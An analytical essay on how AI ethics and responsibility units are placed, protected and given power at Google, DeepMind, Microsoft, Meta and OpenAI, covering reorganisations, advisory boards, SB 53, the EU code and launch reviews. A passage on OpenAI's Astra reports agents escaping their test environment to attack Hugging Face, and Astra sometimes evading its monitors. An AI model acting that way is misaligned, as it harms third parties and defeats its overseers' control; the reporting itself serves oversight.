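A unit's budget has to cover computing as well as salaries, since its researchers may need to run thousands of test conversations on a large model. Companies can easily promise a budget, but outsiders have trouble checking whether they provide it. In May 2021 Marian Croak, the executive in charge of responsible AI research at Google, announced that the company would double its AI ethics research staff. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) found that Google gave few details about its progress.

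An ethics researcher's access determines which questions she can ask. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot that is already on sale, but to influence the next one, she needs the unreleased model and the plans for who will get to use it. She usually gets that access by working near the engineers, which makes her somewhat less independent because she tends to share their managers and deadlines.

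A researcher most needs protection when her findings are unwelcome to her employer. After Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper, Google appointed human resources specialists to review "certain sensitive employee exits", according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). These reviews may catch a manager who acts in anger, but they offer little protection against a decision by senior executives, because the specialists work for them too.

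Staff can also try to protect one another by unionising. In May 2026 a group of DeepMind employees in London sought union recognition, the first formal attempt at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The Pentagon deal was the immediate cause, though the campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have already argued over which staff the union would represent. A recognised union could bargain over pay, hours and holidays and could support an ethicist in a grievance, but it would not get a vote on what Google sells.

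Companies long ago faced the same conflict between access and independence in accounting. Internal auditors work inside the company and can see its books, but under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. The committee approves the audit budget and has a say in whether the head is dismissed. Nothing public suggests that any of the ethics units described so far had such an arrangement.

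### Google's reorganisations from 2021 to 2024

Google has moved its ethics staff often enough to test several of these positions. In February 2021, two months after Gebru's departure, it put its responsible AI teams under Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the groups. The new organisation's head of product told Tech Brew that it combined five or six teams, while product, legal and policy staff with related jobs stayed elsewhere.

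Croak's researchers studied AI systems. A separate Responsible Innovation team, which Google founded in 2018 after the protests over Project Maven, reviewed projects against the company's AI Principles. In 2022 Google moved this team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) called the move a "milestone moment" that would bring more centralised governance across all product areas.

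A company can reasonably place its ethics unit in the compliance office. That office deals with every part of the company, product managers are used to answering its questions, and it has no product of its own to ship. But compliance officers mostly check conduct against existing rules, and many ethical problems with a new technology come up before anyone has written a rule.

According to the same update, Google had recruited 423 volunteers, up from 75 at the end of 2021, to help its paid testers look for fairness and human rights problems in AI products. The volunteers worked in 98 offices and, with their managers' approval, did the testing in the fifth of their working time that Google lets employees spend on their own projects. A manager with a deadline could presumably have moved a volunteer back to regular work.

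In January 2024 Google split the team up. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and 90% of its staff moved to trust and safety, the group that deals with abuse of Google's services. Wired, which broke the story, put the team at about 30 people. Google said it was bringing them to the centre of that group's work, but Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* notes that it was unclear how reviews would now work. Trust and safety also belonged to global affairs, so the staff stayed in the same division. But they no longer had a leader whose whole job was the AI Principles, or a separate team that the rest of the company could find.

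In April 2024, *Building for our AI future*, a note from Pichai to all staff, announced that the responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It also announced that all the building of large models would move out of the research division. Moving the responsible AI teams was clearly right for access, because they would otherwise have been studying models that another division made.

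The move also put the ethicists in a laboratory under great pressure to go faster. Pichai presented the changes as a way to "improve velocity and execution". Google had just dismissed 28 employees after sit-in protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Pichai ended his note by warning staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He was plainly addressing the protesters, but part of an ethicist's job is to raise disruptive issues, and the note mentioned no exception.

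### The move to global affairs in 2026

Two years later Google moved responsibility staff in the opposite direction, after a summer in which DeepMind lost much of its autonomy. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, stopped running it and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and would oversee Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Pichai did not mention the responsibility staff in his note. Kavukcuoglu told employees that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that his "primary focus" was delivering the plan for Gemini, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

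The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive, and one said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

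Ethics staff who lack the authority to stop a project depend on an executive who can refuse it for them. Hassabis, who had talked about the dangers of AI for his entire career, stepped back from chief executive to chair and now advises the people who run the laboratory. His move may have changed less than it seems, because Google signed its Pentagon deal in April, while he was still chief executive, and he defended it afterwards. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist whom Alex Turner had tried to enlist against that deal, left Google on the day Hassabis stepped back.

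Later in August the Wall Street Journal obtained an internal email about Google's plan to move the responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September. The team would join global affairs, which also runs the company's lobbying and public policy. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, members of the team feared they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so would no longer know the right research questions to ask. They also expected their research to become less independent and their chances of detecting threats to fall. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

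Google denied its safety programmes would suffer. It said many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". It also said the team would keep its access, computing and staffing.

The company's argument about closeness is reasonable, because trust and safety had been in global affairs since at least 2024 and the move brought together people who did similar work on models and on products. The move arguably makes the team more independent too, since it no longer answers to an executive whose main job is to deliver Gemini.

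But Pichai's own reasoning from 2024 counts against it. If ethics researchers do better work close to the engineers who build the models, they will presumably do worse work further away, and Google has not explained what changed. DeepMind also still decides which models to release. Google wrote in its February 2026 progress report that model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". The team's findings now have to pass between divisions to reach the people who decide.

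The reporting line is the harder problem. A policy chief who tells legislators that Gemini is safe for children has a reason to dislike a study that finds otherwise, even if he never interferes with it. The refused transfers are also a bad sign, because the people best placed to judge whether they could do their jobs from global affairs thought they couldn't.

Google could at least show that it had kept a promise to preserve the team's access. It could say whether the team still gets each new model as early as before, whether the team can still talk to Gemini's engineers without going through a manager, and whether anyone in global affairs can edit its findings. Google does not appear to have said any of this, and there seems to have been no reporting on the team since September.

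Helen King co-chairs DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. If she moved with the responsibility staff and kept that role, the council now has a co-chair from outside the laboratory it judges, which might make her bolder or easier to ignore.

### Boards and reviewers

Outside oversight has a poor record at AI companies, mostly because the overseers had very little power to compel the companies to act. In principle, it could make up for a unit's weak position inside the company.

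As part of its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The public learned of the board through a leak. Over the next three years, The Guardian asked both companies about it several times and received one answer on the record. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board had convened in early 2016 and that the new Ethics & Society unit was separate from it.

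On paper, this secret board may have been the most powerful ethics body in the industry. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based largely on anonymous interviews, described a legal agreement that would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the laboratory ever built it. No other body discussed here could have taken control of a technology from its owner. But that power would begin only with AGI, and the agreement as described gave the board no role in overseeing ordinary products. Because the board's membership was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether any member was independent of Google.

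DeepMind's leaders also sought a more lasting arrangement, a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks after years of negotiation. Depending on the terms, an independent DeepMind might have been able to refuse a contract or a reorganisation. Without that independence, Pichai can replace the laboratory's chief executive and reassign its staff, as he did in 2026.

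DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers were unpaid public figures who could examine the company's work and publish their findings, but had no power to stop anything. They had a budget for commissioning outside investigations, and they criticised the company in their published annual reports. This was probably the best outside oversight that any part of DeepMind has had. The reviewers could not compel the company to keep the panel, which lasted until November 2018, when Google took over the health team and DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one.

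In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders who could advise the company but not overrule it. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss, among other things, how AI can help authoritarian states and how algorithms treat groups of people differently, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Employees and outsiders objected to some of the members, above all Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council after little more than a week, saying that it "can't function as we wanted", as Afifi-Sabet reported in *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

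An outside board with better access can do more. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The board achieved this result, which is close to the top of the scale of influence, through advice alone.

The board's advice did not bind Axon, as a dispute in 2022 showed. Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced over the board's objections that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon paused the project just before they made their resignations public,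 so the threat of leaving, or the wider outcry, evidently had more effect than the vote. Members can use that threat only once, however, and Axon could no longer consult the nine who left.

Google's most senior body of this kind today is the AGI Futures Council. Unlike the others, it consists of insiders from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. Google says the council's job is to give the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities, risks and impacts of AGI. Its subjects include spreading the benefits widely, technical safety and security, and international standards.

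The council's members advise the bodies they come from, which probably listen to them. Alphabet's directors could order almost anything, but they would be using their powers as directors. Nothing Google has published gives the council itself the power to block a launch or demand a document, and Google has not said that the ethics staff report to the council.

Some Alphabet shareholders have asked for firmer oversight. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records a proposal to add AI to the charter of the board's audit committee, which would then formally oversee AI risks to the human rights of users and others and check how Alphabet carries out its own AI policies. Internal auditors get their standing from a similar arrangement, although the proposal doesn't include a reporting line from ethics staff to the committee. It has little chance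 of passing if Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, oppose it, because together they control a majority of the votes.

### What the law requires

Companies have mostly declined to place binding limits on themselves. Two recent sets of legal rules deal with how AI developers organise responsibility internally, but both concentrate on catastrophes and so don't cover much of an ethics unit's work.

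California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The law lets each company decide who does this work and whom they report to. Google, for example, could move its responsibility staff to global affairs or any other department without violating SB 53.

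SB 53's whistleblower rules are stricter. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors and officers every quarter.

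The difficulty is that "covered" employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack.

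A member of Google's responsibility team in California who tests Gemini for help with biological weapons is almost certainly covered. A colleague there who studies how chatbots affect their users' mental health probably isn't, even if the harm she finds is real and widespread. Older Californian law would still protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal, but ethicists often object to things that are legal.

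The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to assign clear responsibility for systemic risks at every level, including oversight by the board or one of its committees. It also asks them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

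The code also describes a healthy risk culture, in which staff who assess risks are independent enough to resist pressure, can challenge decisions, and do not suffer retaliation for reporting concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. These are examples of good practice, so a company could probably miss one and still say that it follows the code. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

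The code's coverage is somewhat wider than California's. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it requires developers to consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An ethicist who studies how a chatbot sways its users could reasonably claim the code's protections, but one who works on fair hiring or the economics of automation would have a much weaker claim.

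Neither set of rules gives much protection to DeepMind's ethicists in London, who work outside both California and the EU. They depend on Britain's general whistleblowing law, which protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. Evidence that a chatbot was encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves would very likely qualify, but even a well-argued memo against selling the company's models to the Pentagon very likely would not.

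## How ethics review works before a launch

Companies, rather than the law or an outside board, usually decide whether a particular product ships, and they do so in a launch review. No company has published its whole procedure, but enough is known about Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI to follow one product through the process.

### From submission to decision

Suppose a product team wants to give its chatbot a long memory and market it to teenagers as a companion.

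Companies differ on whether product teams must submit their ideas for ethics review. Microsoft requires staff to report any system that meets any of three criteria. At Google, most teams could skip the ethics review until at least early 2024, although every project had to go through a privacy review. OpenAI has a separate review process for severe risks, which starts when a model scores high enough on certain tests.

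The product team then fills in an assessment that describes the intended users, the data, the tests so far, the harms the team foresees and what it has done about them. The people who write this know the product best, but they also have a launch date to meet. The form's questions matter too, because a team that isn't asked about emotional dependence probably won't bring it up. In its 2024 responsibility update, Google said that a research paper classifying the harms of algorithmic systems had informed its pre-launch risk assessments.

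Specialists usually handle routine cases and send hard ones to a committee. The reviewers may also want test results that don't come from the product team. According to Google's December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, a group outside the development team ran some of the tests, using questions the developers had never seen. The group shared only general findings so that nobody could train the model to pass the tests.

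The reviewers can then reach one of four decisions:

- Approve: the companion launches as planned.
- Approve with conditions: it launches for adults only, or with the memory switched off by default.
- Delay: it waits until the team has studied how teenagers use it over several months.
- Refuse: the company drops it.

On the scale of influence, an age limit ranks with a delay, while changing the memory setting is only a mitigation.

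A team that disagrees with the reviewers' decision can usually appeal to someone more senior. Reviewers can have the authority to stop a launch even if the chief executive can later overrule them, but not if the product manager can launch against their advice.

Finally, someone files the assessment, the decision and any conditions. The public gets at most a model card or system card, which describes how a model was made and how it performed in tests. Outsiders would learn most about a review from its refusals, but these are the decisions least likely to become public, because refused products don't get cards.

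### Google's reviews in 2023 and in 2026

Google's Responsible Innovation team, then part of the compliance office, conducted over 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. The figure, cited in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024), comes from Google's own annual report. The team had about 30 people, so if each review had a single reviewer, each person finished one roughly every three weeks. A reviewer could question a product team closely in that time but would hardly be able to study the product's users.

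Product teams brought their projects to the reviewers, who gave feedback and sometimes blocked an idea. Dave reports that they stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Neither the number of these systems nor the dates are public. The reviewers also prompted a decision to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as a person. (Google's ethics researchers have received some credit for a very similar rule.)

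The review was optional for most teams, so its leader, Jen Gennai, had to persuade them to use it. She told a Google conference in 2022 that responsible AI "makes products better", and she argued that early reviews prevent expensive mistakes. This might well persuade a careful product manager, but one who expected a refusal had good reason to avoid the review unless a superior or a company rule required it.

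By 2026 Google had a more regular system. In its February progress report, Google described two tracks. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through Google's launch software and "centralized expert risk reviews", and some also go to forums for particular kinds of application. Google wrote that this happens "systematically", so a team can presumably no longer launch an AI product without a review.

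Some launch conditions have become routine. Google releases models and products in stages across languages and regions, to leave time for safety work on each, and applies stricter protections to users under 18. Both conditions would apply to the companion chatbot.

*Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the post that announced the report, called Google's approach "fully embedded" in product development and research. Embedding reviewers in the launch process is good for coverage, but it may make it harder for them to oppose a launch. Google's figures don't show whether this happens. The company reported over 350 exercises in 2025 in which an internal team attacked its systems to find weaknesses, but it didn't report how many launches it delayed or refused. It also doesn't appear to have said who sits on the Launch Review forum, or whether an ethicist has a vote.

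### DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind has had its own review body for years. In TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim described a committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. They met regularly to discuss how to spread the benefits of the technology, whether to change a line of research, and which projects needed outside advice.

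Outside advice during a review can also lead a company to release more than it otherwise would. Before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in fields from biosecurity to human rights. It had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions but kept them on the experts' advice. Biologists have since learned that low confidence is a good sign that a protein has no fixed shape.

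The body is now called the Responsibility and Safety Council. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, the council, not the Responsible Innovation team, was responsible for ethical review of the company's most advanced models. Google DeepMind describes the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. The AGI Safety Council, under DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, works with it on extreme risks from future systems.

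Google now assigns approval to the Launch Review forum, which is a stronger role than advising. Most likely, the council judges whether a project fits the principles and the forum decides whether the finished model can be released. The same people may sit on both.

It is unclear whether the council survived the 2026 reorganisation. When Google listed its governance forums in February, it named the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council but not this council, though DeepMind's website still described it in March. The responsibility team's planned move to global affairs may also have taken Helen King, one of the council's two chairs, out of DeepMind. Google has not announced whether the council continues, and it ought to say who now checks DeepMind's projects against the AI Principles.

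### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's process is easier to describe because the company has published its triggers. Staff must report an AI system to the Office of Responsible AI if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as a job, a loan or a place at school;
- cause physical or psychological injury;
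- restrict or undermine human rights.

At Microsoft, a specialist team examines each case and gives advice, which often includes requirements beyond the company's normal rules. The team takes the hardest cases to a panel.

In its May 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted over 900 submissions for review since 2019, including nearly 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases concerned generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. Microsoft did not publish how many submissions it refused.

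On paper, this is a better design than Google's was in 2023, because a product manager who expects a refusal can't skip the review without breaking company rules. The triggers also cover harms that are less than catastrophic, such as a hiring tool turning down good candidates. But the product team still has to recognise that its system meets a trigger, and a team building an AI companion for teenagers might sincerely think of it as entertainment.

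### Projects that companies turned down

The best public record of refusals is a September 2021 Reuters investigation based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Claims Journal reprinted it as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021). A panel of executives or other leaders made the decision in each case.

In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud business for help deciding whom to lend money to. A Google committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal, according to Reuters. They reasoned that a system trained on past lending would learn from past discrimination and could repeat it against people of colour and other groups. The committee had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year, and it now ruled out all deals about creditworthiness until someone solved the problem. Google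 had expected such deals to become a market worth billions of dollars a year.

Google also held back new features that would read people's emotions from their faces. Its company-wide panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council, concluded that facial expressions mean different things in different cultures, so the software could easily be wrong or insensitive. A committee in Google's cloud division then blocked engineers' plan to add detection of 13 emotions to an existing product.

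Early in the pandemic, IBM's AI ethics board turned down a client who wanted face recognition that could detect fevers and masks. The board concluded that people could do these checks manually with less intrusion on privacy.

A Microsoft panel spent more than two years debating software that could copy a voice from a short sample, and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. The software might give speech back to people who had lost it, but it could also produce fake recordings of politicians. Microsoft released it in February 2021, but customers had to get the company's approval and prove that the person whose voice they copied had consented.

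These stories come from people who had an interest in telling them, and campaigners told Reuters that internal committees can't be truly independent. The companies themselves said that acting responsibly was in their financial interests, and that they would welcome clear rules if the rules were flexible (Claims Journal, 2021). Still, the refusals look real, because the ethics chiefs described particular clients and votes, and Google gave up business it wanted.

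All of this happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google lost a few contracts in a promising market through a refusal in 2020, whereas refusing in early 2023 would have meant holding back its answer to a competitor that threatened its main business.

### Why counting reviews doesn't measure influence

Counts of reviews and refusals are a poor way to compare companies because they leave out the flawed projects that teams drop or repair before review. Suppose firms A and B each start 100 AI projects in a year, and 20 at each firm have a serious flaw. A's reviewers are known to be strict, so its teams drop 10 of the flawed projects and repair 8 others before review. B's teams do neither, so 20 flawed projects reach review at B and only 2 at A.

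| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 100 | 100 |
| Projects with a serious flaw | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed projects dropped before review | 10 | 0 |
| Flawed projects repaired before review | 8 | 0 |
| Reviews | 90 | 100 |
| Refusals | 2 | 6 |
| Flawed products launched | 0 | 14 |

B can report more reviews and three times as many refusals, but 14 flawed products reach its users and none reach A's.

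A's clean record also doesn't prove that its reviewers were responsible for it. Suppose that 15 of those 18 early changes would have happened anyway, because customers weren't interested or the engineers noticed the flaw themselves. Then review at A prevented only 3 + 2 = 5 flawed launches. If B's six refused projects would otherwise have launched, review at B prevented 6, which puts B ahead of A with the same numbers in the table.

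No company publishes an estimate of how many flawed products would have launched without ethics review, which is the number that matters. The 500 reviews at Google are particularly hard to interpret because most teams chose whether to request one. If only the careful teams did, the reviewers spent the year on the projects that needed them least. A company could make the effect of review easier to judge by publishing the original plan and a description of the launched product for a sample of projects, with the reason for each change.

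### Bard's risk assessment

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. The next month, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported that two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team had recommended blocking the release. The reviewers thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and wasn't ready despite its safeguards. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai, who led the team, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the severity of the risks.

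Gennai disputed this. She told the newspaper Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

Both accounts may be partly right, and Google effectively claims in its reply that the review narrowed the launch. But Gennai's defence is worrying because, if reviewers may not recommend against releasing an "experiment", a company can avoid the most serious kind of objection by calling a product one. Bard, the "experiment" in this case, was open to the public in two countries through a waiting list.

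In this episode, according to the sources, the reviewers' own manager removed their recommendation, so nobody had to overrule them in front of a committee. One remedy would be to send the reviewers' original text to the decision-maker and let managers add comments but not delete anything.

### Meta's automated assessments and its chatbot rules

In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported on internal documents about Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it went out. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

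Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents NPR had seen suggested that it was also considering automation in some sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that product managers and engineers are not experts in these matters, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking.

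Meta's case for automatic approval is reasonable, because a company that changes its apps constantly can't have a committee discuss every small change. A quick automatic check is also better than having tired reviewers approve changes without reading about them. But the system relies on the product team's answers to decide whether a change is low-risk, and the riskiest change may be one whose dangers the team hasn't noticed. Meta could check for such mistakes by having people review a random sample of the automatic approvals and publishing how often they disagreed with the system.

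Human review also failed at Meta. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist, whom Reuters did not name, had approved the document.

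Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the examples, Meta removed them and said they "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". A spokesman admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

What the chief ethicist saw or objected to is not public. Several departments signed the long document, and each may have assumed that another had checked the worst passages. They may also have read those passages and agreed with them. In either case, the ethicist's signature did not protect children, and the company changed the rule because a journalist obtained the document.

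### Written danger thresholds and OpenAI's Astra

A company can also write down in advance what would make a model too dangerous and how it will respond, rather than rely on judgement as the reviews above do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

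In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if either of two things is true:

- Without human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. A board committee oversees the process. In September 2024, OpenAI made this committee independent of management and gave it authority, together with the full board, to delay a release over safety concerns.

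On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

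OpenAI had already slowed down by then because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Blueprint for Free Speech, summarising OpenAI's technical report, says that 1,200 agents built a message board and shared a way out of their closed test environment, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring alone took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

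The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The safeguards included training the model to refuse more attacks. In a test that used tricks to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released it on 3 September and at first limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

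OpenAI delayed the release and narrowed the launch to its own disadvantage, and it had no ethics unit that could be credited with either change. It is less certain how long the threshold delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced a date and the July attack might have led to much of the same work without a written framework.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Its defenders can argue that a full halt was unnecessary because OpenAI had specified those requirements by the time it reached a firm conclusion about Astra. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have halted all further development until the requirements were complete, because it could not rule out the danger.

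Even so, the threshold had an advantage over the Bard review. Once OpenAI had published a definition of Critical and had test results close to it, nobody could hide the problem by deleting a sentence from a memo, and outsiders could compare the company's actions with its promises.

OpenAI has since moved part of this review to an earlier stage. Astra models must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them widely inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm during a training run, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, which is closer to the authority to stop a project than any power an ethics unit is known to have.

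The card also reports problems that did not prevent the release. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. No threshold in the framework determined whether such findings were acceptable, so OpenAI had to use its judgement.

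A company can also rewrite its thresholds. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and others did not. OpenAI said during the Astra slowdown that it would revise its framework again.

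The larger limitation for ethicists is the narrow range of dangers that OpenAI tracks. A danger qualifies only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and if it is also new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to repair. The lending system that Google refused in 2020 would not have come close to qualifying, since banks have long discriminated without AI. The companion for teenagers wouldn't have either, because any harm would build up slowly over many conversations. OpenAI did test how Astra handles emotional reliance in users under 18, and Astra scored better than its predecessor, but OpenAI does not appear to have set a minimum score for release.

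## How ethics research gets into models and products

Like OpenAI's test of emotional reliance in teenagers, a lot of ethics research ends as a measurement that no launch seems to depend on. To change a product, it usually has to pass through five stages, and different people have to agree at each. Take flattery again:

1. Researchers show that chatbots flatter people and explain why this is harmful. They need a manager who will pay for the study.
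2. They turn the finding into a measure, such as the share of hopeless business plans that a chatbot praises. Engineers have to accept that the number means something. Part of the original concern often gets lost here, because the part that is easy to count is seldom the whole harm.
3. The testing team runs the measure on every new version. Its head has to find the staff and computing power.
4. Someone senior attaches a consequence. For example, a model that praises more than one bad plan in ten goes back for retraining. The executive in charge of the launch must agree, and she may lose her date because of it.
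5. The product team makes the change, and puts up with the complaints if users liked being flattered.

The order of the stages can vary. In its 2026 progress report, Google lists policies before testing, which makes sense for a harm like child abuse, where the need for a rule is clear without a study. Companies also skip stages, especially when a newspaper finds the problem before they do.

The process is most likely to break down between routine testing and acting on the results. At that point, ethicists go from asking for time and computing resources to asking for power over a launch.

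An ethics unit has the strongest claim to credit for a product change when its findings came before the decision and nobody outside the company was demanding the same change.

### Twitter's image-cropping tool

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically. A machine-learning model predicted how strongly each point in a photo would draw people's gaze (its saliency), and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the software had kept a white face and cut out a Black one. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies.

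Twitter's machine-learning ethics researchers tested the cropping model systematically, because a few striking examples don't establish a pattern. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records their sex and ethnic group. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men in all six possible pairings. For each pairing, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and noted which person the model picked, repeating this 10,000 times.

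The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. It picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. In its summary of the results, Twitter reported a departure from an even split of 8% for gender and 4% for race. The racial gap was wider among women (7%) than among men (2%).

The researchers used a standard called demographic parity, which requires the model to pick each group about equally often. The model fails group *a* relative to group *b* if

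P(picks *a*) / P(picks *b*) ≤ 1 − ε

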